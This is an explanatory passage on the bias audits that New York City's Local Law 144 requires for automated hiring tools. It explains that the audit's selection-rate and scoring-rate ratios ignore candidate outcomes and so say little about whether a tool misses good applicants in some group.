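Some claims of fairness rest on a legally required audit that uses neither family of rates. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that screen candidates with automated tools must commission an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and racial group and divides it by the highest group's rate. If the tool produces a score, the auditor instead uses the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median.

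Neither calculation uses the outcome, such as whether the candidate would have done the job well. As with any test of equal selection rates, a tool that picked candidates at random would score well, and one that made no mistakes could score badly.

The rule is practical, because employers rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed. They could often calculate the PPV from the performance of the people they hired, but the rule doesn't require it. The rule also sets no minimum ratio. A completed New York audit therefore shows only that someone compared selection or scoring rates. A candidate who wants to know whether the tool overlooks good applicants from one group more often than another would need different data.
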